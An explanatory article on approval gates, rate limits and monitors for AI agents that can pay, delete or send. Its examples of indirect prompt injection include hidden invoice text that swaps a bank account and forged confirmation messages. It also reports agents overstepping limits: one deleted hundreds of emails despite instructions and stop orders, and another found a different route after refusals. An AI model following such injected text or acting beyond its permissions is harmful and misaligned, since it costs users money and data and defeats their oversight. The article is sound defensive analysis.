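# Human approval and rate limits for high-risk AI agent actions

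## What an approval gate is and what it has to catch

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, step by step. Depending on the tools, it can pay an invoice, delete a folder, send an email or run a command on a server. An approval gate is a point outside the model where such an action waits until a person allows or refuses it. Gates are needed because an agent's errors can do direct harm. A chatbot's wrong sentence usually stays on the screen, but Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that the same error in live software can become a deleted file, a leaked secret or an unintended transfer.

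### From a request to a tool call

The model only produces text. A host program runs the model and connects it to everything else. It gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes, such as a recipient, an amount or a file path. When the task needs a tool, the model writes a tool call, which names the tool and fills in its parameters. The host program reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next step.

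In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) write each call as a pair (g, θ), where g is the tool and θ its parameters. The model chooses the pair based on the user's task, the tool descriptions and the whole history of earlier calls and results. The history is the weak point because it includes every email, web page or invoice the agent has opened, so text written by a stranger feeds into the computation that picks the amount and the account number.

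Take an invented company whose agent pays about four invoices in an eight-hour working day. One of them, for £4,860, comes from a supplier called Northfield Paper. The company's records hold an account for Northfield ending 4417. The invoice file also contains hidden text, invisible to a person who opens it but readable by the agent, which replaces that account with another ending 9032. The agent reads the file and writes this call:

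`pay_invoice(payee="Northfield Paper", amount="£4,860", account="…9032")`

No money has moved at this point, because the call is still only a line of text. At the gate, the host program holds the call before it reaches the bank, shows a person an approval dialogue, and runs or discards the call depending on the answer. Chen and colleagues draw a general distinction between the action a model selects and the permission the system exercises. A gate controls whether the system uses its permission to carry out the selected action.

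### Why an instruction to the model is not a gate

Telling an agent to ask before it acts does not guarantee that it will. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave that instruction to OpenClaw, an open-source agent connected to her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it to take no action until she said so. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that she twice ordered it to stop, in different words, before she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

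Yue thinks the size of the inbox triggered compaction, a step in which the agent compresses its earlier context to make room, and that her instruction was lost in the process, though she did not claim to have identified every cause. The same setup had run without trouble on a small test inbox for weeks, which shows that success in a small trial does not guarantee success on a larger inbox.

If an agent looks for permission in the conversation, an attacker can forge it, because the agent's instructions and the attacker's text sit in the same context. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public attack competition in which participants planted invented exchanges between user and assistant. One example included a request for confirmation and the user's "yes". Participants used fabricated messages of this general type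 in 56,909 attempts, and about 3.7% of those succeeded.

A narrow request does not reliably limit what an agent does, either. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an email assistant on 4,200 pairs of professional emails that differed in a single clause. When the user had asked only for something like a summary, an assistant running on Llama-3.3-70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed prior authorisation and 49.8% of those that did not. A version of the model trained to resist prompt injection replied to 88.2% and 85.1%, respectively. These results show that a model can go beyond the user's request, but the percentages are weak evidence about current products, because Llama-3.3-70B is an old model and the system prompt let the assistant act where it judged this appropriate.

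A real gate therefore takes the decision away from the model. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, that the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in a prompt affect only what the model attempts. Each rule allows a tool, denies it or asks the user first. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Developers can add their own checks, called hooks, but a hook that returns "allow" does not skip the deny and ask rules.

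For the same reason, the person's answer must reach the host program without passing through the model. The host program must also draw the approval dialogue itself, because an attacker who can write into the dialogue can forge it.

This type of gate checks a call as written, before it runs. A sandbox restricts what a command can do once it has started by limiting its access to files and the network. In its guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont notes that the operating system enforces those limits on a command and on every process the command starts. The company in the invoice example would want both, but a sandbox cannot determine which of two bank accounts belongs to Northfield.

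### How mistakes, overreach and injection look to the approver

Some harmful calls are mistakes. The agent misreads a figure, mixes up two suppliers or points a command at the wrong folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, from August 2026, attributes the deletion to a variable collision, in which one name in a script stands for two different things. Mistakes aren't disguised, and they usually conflict with something the approver already knows. If the agent proposes to pay Northfield £48,600, or to pay the same invoice twice, anyone who compares the call with the invoice can see the error.

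Overreach is an action beyond what the user asked for, with no attacker involved. Anthropic lists it in its threat model as overeager behaviour, such as when an agent logs in with a password or key it came across, or removes a file that seemed to block its work. Overreach is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. Suppose the agent pays Northfield correctly and then proposes to delete two older invoices as duplicates. Every parameter of the deletion may be accurate, but nobody asked for it, and the approver can see this only by remembering the original request, which may be an hour old and may have come from a colleague.

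Indirect prompt injection means instructions planted in a page, file, email or tool result that the agent reads and then follows. *CounterSteer* (2026) separates tool hijack, where the planted text triggers a tool of the attacker's choosing, from parameter manipulation, where the agent calls the legitimate tool with the attacker's content in one of its arguments. An approver may notice something odd if an invoice agent suddenly asks to email the payroll file to an unknown address. The Northfield call is harder to catch because it shows a known supplier, a real invoice and the correct amount.

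The approver can refuse a bad action without knowing why the agent proposed it. But a dialogue that helps the approver catch one kind of problem can be useless for another. Showing the user's original request helps the approver see when the agent is doing more than the user asked, but the approver can detect a swapped account number only by comparing it with the account on file.

### The right tool with a wrong value

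*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates parameter manipulation with a banking example. A user asks the agent to split the cost of a team dinner and send half to a colleague, and a planted "correction" changes the total. The agent picks the right tool and colleague but calculates the transfer from the false total.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report, the organisers also chose harmful actions close to the agent's ongoing work. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the competition with several AI developers and government institutes. Each of the 41 scenarios had an ordinary user task, a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, and one harmful action. In one scenario, the harmful action for an agent sorting email was to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. Such an agent routinely marks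 mail as read, so the harm lies entirely in which message it marks. In some other scenarios the action itself was harmful (in one type, a coding agent had to insert a backdoor while fixing a bug), but in all of them the call fitted the kind of work the agent was doing.

An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the action and, in most scenarios, also gave a final answer that showed no sign of the attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools directly, as an invoice agent does. The rate was 4.82% for these agents, 3.13% for agents that operated a screen, and 2.51% for coding agents.

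Several features push these rates above what a real deployment would see. Participants could read the conversation and knew the exact call they had to provoke, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off their protective filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on what a single-turn attack achieves. The models also date from 2025. However, the headline rate leaves out attacks in which the agent carried out the harmful action but revealed it in its answer, which makes the rate lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, roughly double its headline rate. The higher figure is the relevant one for designing a gate, since the gate has to stop the call whether or not the agent would have mentioned it afterwards.

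Two benchmarks focus on altered values. Wang and colleagues built 144 paired cases, each running one user task with and without planted text. In one of their illustrations, which is almost the Northfield case, an attacker's account becomes the destination of a transfer although the protected payee record has not changed. Without a defence, the attacker's value reached the executed call in 93.06% of cases on Qwen3.6-27B and 57.64% on GPT-4o. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) found a much lower average of 17.0% across five other models. Their set-up probably explains part of the difference, because in all 90 of their cases the user's request fixes the decision or names the record that settles it. In one case, the agent has to resolve a dispute over a damaged item, where the buyer's evidence puts the refund at $1,074.99 but the order record authorises $899.99.

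Zhang and colleagues also examined runs with two automated defences that check calls before execution. In those runs, the agents issued 173 attacked calls and the defences blocked 11, all through checks on the arguments. Checks on the tool alone, such as a list of permitted tools, blocked none because the task needed the tool. A human approver can miss an attack in the same way. Someone who reads "Pay Northfield Paper?" and clicks yes has checked only the tool and the payee's name, and the attacker changed neither.

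Better filters on incoming text will not solve this problem. In the email experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether two injection classifiers could distinguish emails that claimed authority from their neutral twins. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The researchers also argue informally that no fixed policy can block every attack of this type without also blocking honest messages. For example, a supplier's real notice of a new bank account can match a false one word for word, and the agent lacks the evidence to tell them apart when it has to decide. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) draws a compatible conclusion from practice, that filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks and designers should limit the damage on the assumption that some will succeed.

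This is also the best argument for putting a person at the gate, because a person can get the missing evidence, for instance by calling Northfield on a number already on file. But the person may not think to do so, since people approve bad requests far more often than designers tend to assume.

### What a gate, a rate limit and a monitor can each stop

An approval gate is usually combined with a rate limit and a monitor. The rate limit caps the number of calls, or their total value, in a given time. The monitor compares the agent's calls with its normal work and raises an alarm when they diverge. OpenAI explains the reasoning with the example of a customer support worker who can give refunds. Some customers will succeed in deceiving the worker, so the company's software limits how much any customer can receive and flags likely phishing emails, neither of which depends on the worker's judgement.

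| Control | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A single harmful call, before it runs | A call that the approver takes for normal, or one that the rules never send to a person |
| Rate limit | Everything above the cap, even with nobody watching | Any harmful call that fits under the cap |
| Monitor | The later calls in an unusual run, if the alarm halts the agent or someone responds in time | Calls that ran before the alarm, or a lone call that fits the usual pattern |

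Neither the rate limit nor the monitor catches the Northfield payment. It is one of four payments that day, and £4,860 is the correct amount for a genuine invoice. Any cap that lets the company pay its bills would allow it, and a monitor that counts calls would detect nothing unusual. That leaves the approval gate, which can stop the payment only if the reviewer checks the account number.

In Yue's case, by contrast, a cap of twenty deletions an hour, enforced by the host program, would have stopped the agent at the twentieth email while she was still typing on her phone. A gate would have held the first deletion, but an approver who faces several hundred such prompts in a row may well stop reading them. A rate limit would also help if hidden text made the invoice agent send fifty small payments to the account ending 9032. Each payment might look harmless in an approval dialogue, but an agent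 that normally makes four a day would hit a sensible limit within the hour and set off the monitor well before the last payment.

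## How often people catch a bad request

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer at a gate refuses. Researchers can't measure it from ordinary use, because nobody knows how many of the approved requests were harmful. They have to plant a bad request among normal ones and record whether the reviewer approves it. Anthropic did this in 2026 with more than a thousand people, and most of them approved the bad request.

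### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code used to ask the developer by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, in new sessions on several plans, a classifier would allow or block tool calls in place of a person. To support the change, Anthropic compared the classifier with people.

A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, who worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

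Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The human figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the gap.

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused 6 that the reviewer had allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

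| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

The overlap gives a rough idea of what a person would add to the reviewer. People refused 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through, or about 5%, and nearly 15% of the commands that it blocked. The commands that the reviewer missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch as well, although six refusals are too few to be sure. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. In a real combination, people might check less carefully because they know a machine is also checking, or more carefully because they see fewer prompts.

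Testers got worse at catching dangerous commands as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may reflect differences between the testers who reached the fiftieth prompt and those who did not, since Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Even early in a session, about five testers in six approved the dangerous command, so asking for approval less often could still leave most bad requests uncaught.

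### How far the 13.6% applies elsewhere

Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison and published the result in the post that made that product the default. The post does not list the dangerous commands or explain how Anthropic chose them. This casts more doubt on the reviewer's 89% than on the testers' 13.6%, because commands that closely match the reviewer's own block rules would be easy for it to catch. The experiment also lacks a count of safe commands wrongly refused by either side, and a reviewer could score 100% by refusing everything. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the reviewer wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary calls made by the company's own staff.

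The experiment compares the reviewer with paid testers clicking through prompts. That is a lower standard than a careful person, and Anthropic does not claim that the reviewer beats one. In the earlier post, Anthropic concedes that the reviewer is arguably a step back for someone who checks every action carefully, and in the August announcement it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

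The testers were also working in a borrowed environment, with nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is about to be deleted may well read the command more closely. The testers knew about the evaluation, which may have led some to try harder and others to assume that nothing in a test could do real damage.

How often prompts appear and how obvious the danger is also matter. The testers saw one dangerous command in a stream of routine ones, much like someone approving requests from a coding agent that asks dozens or hundreds of times a day. The invoice agent from the Northfield example asks about four times a day, so its approver would need more than twelve working days to see 50 prompts and might stay more alert than the testers did. But the testers' command was obviously dangerous, while the Northfield payment looks normal to anyone who does not check the account number.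 The test does not establish that the invoice approver would miss the bad payment, but there is little reason to expect a high catch rate for either agent.

An experiment with easier conditions produced a much higher figure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared several permission designs. In one design, 34 people without a professional software background had to allow or deny every action an agent proposed during a simulated day of email, travel and tidying up after a trip. Of the 18 proposed actions, 11 were necessary for the day's stated goals and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants refused 59.6% of the overreach actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

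Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Seven of Yan's 18 prompts deserved suspicion, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad prompt in a session. Yan also wrote the prompts in plain language, included the recipient, amount or data involved, and did not disguise the actions. Yan's study took about 11 minutes. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most.

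In Yan's study, removing harmless prompts did not raise the share of overreach actions people refused. For a separate group of 44 people, an automated check had already cleared eight of the necessary actions, leaving ten prompts, seven of them for overreach. This group refused 53.9% of the overreach actions, no more than the people who saw all 18 prompts. The session was short, though, so people had little time to tire of harmless prompts.

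The 59.6% is also not a catch rate for attacks, because Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, whether or not it did harm. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, and 12 let it add $12 of travel insurance. Some of them may have liked the idea. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The participants faced no real consequences, and the tool calls did not contain the kind of swapped value an attacker would use.

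### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Most companies that run agents have no planted requests to learn from, only a log of approvals. A very high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading the requests. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. The company concludes that many users are clicking by reflex, but grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

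That qualification matters a great deal, as a little algebra shows. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the person refuses anyway, perhaps because they want the agent to try something else. Then:

approval rate = (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h*(1 − *c*)

Suppose that one request in a hundred is harmful and that people refuse 2% of the harmless ones. A reviewer who catches every harmful request approves 97.0% of all requests. One with the testers' catch rate of 13.6% approves 97.9%, and one who catches none approves 98.0%. The best and worst reviewers differ by one percentage point, and a small change in *f*, the share of harmless requests refused, would hide that difference. The 97% approval rate in Anthropic's logs therefore doesn't show how often people catch harmful requests.

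The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret because, under the formula, the approval rate goes up both when people pay less attention and when the agent proposes fewer bad commands. Participants in Yan's study who judged every action approved only about 73% of their prompts, largely because so many of those prompts were for things nobody had asked for.

Better evidence of impatience comes from people who turn off approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. Some of these people work in isolated environments where the risk is small. But the approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see, so it leaves out all of these unreviewed commands. Anthropic also reports that users push back far more often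 when the agent presents a whole plan, rejecting 39% of plans. This shows that they can say no, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, so the gap between the rejection rates for plans and for individual prompts doesn't measure inattention.

### Habituation to prompts that are nearly always safe

People pay less attention to a prompt they have seen many times. Psychologists call this habituation, and researchers studied it in computer security long before AI agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Felt and colleagues reported that people paid limited attention to permission requests and had limited understanding of them. Vance and colleagues followed people over time in a 2018 study, using brain imaging, eye tracking and field experiments, and linked repeated exposure to security warnings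 with falling attention.

At the invoice company, the approver may have allowed two hundred payments without a problem by the time the Northfield payment arrives. They have learned that clicking yes finishes the job and that nothing bad follows. The new dialogue looks like all the others except for four digits, in a place the approver has never needed to check. They no longer treat the prompt as a decision, so they approve the false payment out of habit.

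The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this account, but tiredness or a wish to finish could also explain it. The cause matters because a break might help a tired reviewer but not undo a habit learned over weeks. Anthropic's data cover single sessions and can't be used to tell these causes apart.

Research on phones and browsers supports the general tendency, but it cannot provide a catch rate for agents because the requests differ. An Android app asked for access to a defined resource, such as the user's contacts or location, whereas a coding agent writes new commands as its task unfolds. Salerno and colleagues point out that the developer has to judge both what a command will do and whether it belongs to the task. The second judgement requires some memory of what the agent was supposed to be doing. Salerno and colleagues also cite another older result, from 2015, in which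 Wijesekera and colleagues found that people's willingness to grant an Android permission depended on the context. This may matter more for agents than it did for phones. If the same is true of agents, a person's approval of one deletion does not reliably show whether they would approve a different one later.

### What developers report reading

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 31.8% said they check the file named in the request, 25.2% said they focus on the command or title, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some gave more than one of these answers.

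These figures are self-reports, and they depend on the wording of the question. When asked about attention instead of reading, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, a share that Salerno and colleagues think is probably too low. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." The survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so it may over-represent people with strong views. It cannot contradict the experiment, which involved different people and recorded what they did. But a manager who asks staff whether they read the prompts should expect a more reassuring result than one who tests them with a planted request.

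The survey is more useful for learning what makes people check requests more carefully. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, 63.6% with unexpected requests, and 30.8% at work than on personal projects. Time pressure has the opposite effect. One interviewee said that careful checking defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that, with three hours left to deliver, they skipped review altogether, then tested the result and shipped it.

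Some of these habits would help approvers catch mistakes and overreach, such as an unexpected request to delete old invoices. The Northfield payment would not raise the same suspicion, because the approver expects it. Developers say they save effort by relying on whether a request is expected, which helps an attacker who changes one value inside a normal task.

Some permission systems predict what a user will allow from what that user allowed before. Salerno and colleagues also conclude that if people approve requests because they are tired or in a hurry, such a system will treat those approvals as considered preferences. After two hundred quick approvals, it could begin to pay invoices on its own, with no better evidence about the account number than the approver had.

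### Noticing that an agent has been deceived

Reading a prompt does not help much if the reader trusts the agent that produced it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are You Sure?* using HAT-Lab, a platform that simulates working with an agent. They recruited 303 people online and gave each person three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, replying to email or booking a trip. In every task, they had corrupted what the agent read, its memory or its tools. The participants did not know the study was about security.

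Each participant saw one of three warnings. The mildest was a disclaimer shown once at the start. The next was a small icon and reminder beside every response. The strongest was an alert that appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, which participants had to acknowledge before they could continue working. After the tasks, the researchers asked whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

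The noticing rate was 8.6% with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Three quarters of the responses in the alert group still reported nothing unusual, even though the alert had appeared because something was wrong. A gate that interrupts for every sensitive call gives people a weaker hint than this alert did, because most of the calls it interrupts are harmless.

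The gains differed widely between tasks:

| Task | What the attack did | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | Made the letter worse | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | Disabled a tool through a fake citation | 9.8% | 50% |
| Travel booking | Inflated a price to favour another vendor | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | Leaked information in a reply, then deleted it | 9.3% | 15% |

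Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the effort that checking takes. A reader can judge a letter or a search result almost at a glance, but checking an itinerary or the authenticity of an email takes detailed work. When the alert interrupted people during these harder tasks, many did not know where to look. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, a search tool that stops working is easier to notice than an inflated fare, which looks like any other fare. Of the four attacks, the travel attack is the most similar to the Northfield case, because it puts a single wrong value in an otherwise normal answer. It was also among the attacks where the alert helped least.

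The samples behind this table are small, and the paper reports their sizes inconsistently. The text gives the three groups 101, 103 and 99 members, but the tables give them 183, 60 and 60. The task percentages fit the tables better. If 60 people saw the alert and each did three of the nine tasks, about 20 people did each task, so 15% means three people and 50% means ten. If so, the contrast between easy and laborious checking is suggestive, but the exact gain for any one task means little. One passage also gives 2.7% and 17.2% as the noticing rates for the disclaimer and the alert. Elsewhere Li and colleagues use 2.7% for the share of people who correctly identified the attack, so this passage probably confuses the two measures.

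HAT-Lab's percentages are not catch rates, because the study did not measure refusals of tool calls. In most of its tasks, participants could accept or question an answer but had no pending action to stop. The researchers also asked their question after all three tasks, when participants could have forgotten a passing doubt.

The study helps explain why people miss attacks. Before starting, 75.3% of participants were confident they could spot problems with AI, but they noticed attacks no more often than the others (8.0% against 8.9%). Some participants checked only the first few items and, when those looked right, trusted the rest. Others took the warnings as a sign that the system was well built. Among participants who missed the attack, those who had seen the reminder or the alert often reported more trust in agents afterwards. An approval dialogue could have the same effect, making approvers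 think someone has considered safety even if they are the only check.

Technical expertise did not protect people. Domain professionals noticed slightly less than general users under all three warnings (6.8% against 9.6% with the disclaimer, for example). Li and colleagues call this an expert's paradox and suggest that specialists judge the quality of the agent's work but trust its process. The differences are small and the groups modest, so the finding is a reason not to rely on experts, but only weak evidence that they are worse. People who trusted the agent less during the task noticed more (23.2% against 7.0%), but their lower trust may be a result of noticing something odd rather than the cause.

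### Refusing without noticing

A person can refuse a bad action without understanding what is wrong with it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this from a study of manipulative web interfaces, which push visitors towards choices they would not otherwise make. The test sites included a pre-ticked box for sharing the visitor's data and a shop that quietly added an extra item to the basket.

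The researchers gave 22 people 16 such tasks. Each participant did eight alone and supervised an agent, OpenAI's Operator, for the other eight. Supervisors watched a recording of the agent at work and either let it play, which counted as approval, or skipped the task, which counted as disagreement. Tang and colleagues write that people avoided more manipulation under supervision in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show higher avoidance in ten tasks, the same in four and lower in two. Avoidance rose most for pre-ticked boxes, from 33.3% when people worked alone to 80.0% when they supervised. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person can shift a result by about nine percentage points.

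At the same time, people noticed less manipulation when supervising an agent, with 66% saying they had seen none, compared with 59% after working alone. Supervisors often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as agreeing to terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided a trick they had not noticed. This is partly useful for an approval gate, since a reviewer who refuses out of vague unease still stops the call. But an agent that behaves exactly as expected while using a false account number gives the reviewer no reason to feel uneasy.

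Some of the improvement came from the agent rather than the people supervising it. When the researchers had earlier tested Operator by itself, it avoided the manipulation unaided in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. With people supervising, the avoidance rate was above 90% in each of those 11 tasks and ranged from 25.0% to 81.8% in the other five. The five tasks where Operator had asked for help were also the hardest for people working alone, so the handover did not necessarily cause the failures.

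The participants' explanations suggest why. Most divided their attention between a panel with the agent's written plan and another with its actions, and eight described switching back and forth, often missing rapid changes. Thirteen said they had to guess the reasons for the agent's choices. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. An approver at a gate sees even less, because the dialogue contains only one proposed call and whatever evidence the designer included. If the Northfield dialogue leaves out the account on file, the approver has to remember that it exists, find it and compare the last four digits in the few seconds people tend to spend on a prompt.

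## Deciding which actions go to a person

People miss many bad requests, and in Anthropic's test they missed more as the number of prompts grew. A gate should therefore interrupt people rarely, and only for tool calls that could do real damage. To do this, the host program has to sort every call before anyone sees it.

### A procedure for sorting calls

The host program runs a call immediately, passes it to an automated reviewer such as Anthropic's classifier, holds it for a person's approval, or refuses it.

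Five properties of the call should decide the outcome. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action, and at what cost. Value at risk is the most the company could lose from the call. Destination is where the money, data or message ends up. Data sensitivity is whether the call involves data such as passwords, payroll or confidential plans. Exposure is whether the agent has read, since the user made the request, anything an outsider could have written, such as a web page or a supplier's invoice.

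The host program can apply these steps in order and stop at the first one that fits:

1. Refuse the call if it appears on a short list of actions that nobody should approve from a dialogue, such as publishing payroll data or deleting the backups.
2. Hold the call for a person if its effect is hard to undo and at least one of these is true: the value exceeds a set limit, the data is sensitive, or neither the user's request nor the company's records authorise the destination or target.
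3. Run the call at once if its parameters fully show what it does, someone could easily undo it, it sends nothing outside the company and it touches no sensitive data. Once the agent has read outside content, only calls that read still qualify. Fetching a web page counts as sending, because the address itself can carry data out.
4. Send everything else to the automated reviewer, which allows the call, blocks it or passes it to a person. If the reviewer fails or is unsure, a person decides.

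No study has tested this exact procedure, but its parts resemble what vendors and users already do. Anthropic aims its classifier at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant read-only access, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 67.3% were less willing when a request did not fit the task. These answers suggest that people would find such a procedure reasonable, but they are not evidence that it stops attacks.

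The refusal list exists because a tired person might say yes to a prompt. In Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A refusal should also cover the outcome, whichever tool the agent uses to reach it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests, then watched the agent carry on by another route, with no way to tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

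In the procedure above, exposure to outside content removes automatic approval for any call that changes or sends data. The call goes to a person only if something else is also wrong, such as an account number that the company has no record of. The invoice agent reads a supplier's file before every payment, so if exposure alone were enough, every payment would go to a person.

### One payment, one deletion and one shared file

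Suppose the invoice company sets its value limit at £10,000, and the agent proposes the payment from the Northfield example:

`pay_invoice(payee="Northfield Paper", amount="£4,860", account="…9032")`

Paying a supplier isn't on the refusal list. At step 2, the payment is hard to undo because the company can't count on getting a bank transfer back. The amount is under the limit, but the user asked only for Northfield to be paid, and the company's records hold a different account. Nothing authorises the account ending 9032, so the call goes to a person. If the account ended in 4417, the call would pass step 2, fail step 3 because it is still hard to undo, and go to the automated reviewer.

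A rule that checked only the tool's name could not separate these two payments, so it would send either all four of the day's payments to a person or none.

The company could be stricter and refuse every payment to an account that isn't on file. Someone would then have to phone the supplier and update the record before the agent could pay. Genuine account changes would take longer, but the decision would move from a prompt that people answer in seconds to a process dedicated to checking the account.

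Next, the agent proposes to delete two older invoices that it takes for duplicates:

`delete_files(files=["NP-0311.pdf", "NP-0312.pdf"], permanent=false)`

The company's storage keeps deleted files for 30 days, so the deletion is easy to undo and step 2 does not apply. Step 3 doesn't apply either, because the agent has just read a supplier's invoice and this call does more than read. The call therefore goes to the automated reviewer, which should detect that nobody asked for a deletion. With `permanent=true`, the call would permanently delete the files without a request to do so, so step 2 would send it to a person.

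Finally, the agent tries to share a spreadsheet:

`share_file(file="payroll-september.xlsx", access="anyone with the link")`

This call is on the refusal list, so the host program rejects it without asking anyone. If the access value were the payroll manager's name, the refusal would not apply. The call would still go to a person, because withdrawing access later would not make a reader forget what the file contained.

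Yan also built a prototype in which a language model read each tool's name, description and input format and labelled it by what it does, such as spending, sending or deleting. On 100 tools the model had not seen before, its main label matched the human annotators' label 90% of the time. Yan then simulated a rule that banned one category at a time. The bans missed 14% of the tools that belonged to the category and stopped 4% of those that did not. Sending the model's low-confidence cases to a person cut the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary stops to 7%. These rates measure errors in classifying tools. The prototype never looked at individual calls or their parameters, so it would have treated both Northfield payments alike even with perfect labels.

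### When the parameters do not show the effect

A payment call shows its full effect, but a shell command may not. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs instructions in a file called a Makefile. Those instructions delete only the build folder in one project, but delete the source code and its entire history in another. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

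The Caper system runs an agent's command before anyone approves it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, cuts the network connection, runs the command and records what happens. A language model then receives a short report of the files that changed, the connections the command attempted and any passwords it read. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

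Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks that hid damage inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without the report, the approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the twins, and harm fell to 7.8%. A weaker approving model also blocked far fewer harmless commands with the report, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, so the report helps only if the approver can judge the evidence in it.

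They also ran Claude Code's auto mode on the same tasks, and 62.7% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. Replacing the built-in classifier with Caper cut this to 6.9%. Both setups used other companies' models as the agent and the reviewer, so the comparison is evidence about whether to judge text or effects, but it doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships.

Trial runs work for changes inside a container but not for actions like bank transfers, which can't be rolled back. A hostile program could also detect the trial and wait until later to do its damage. Neither test set included an attacker who tried this.

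### How vendors sort calls

In auto mode, Anthropic divides Claude Code's tool calls into three tiers. Reading, searching and calls that match a narrow rule set by the user need no review. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because a developer can inspect and reverse them with version control. A classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web fetches and calls to outside services.

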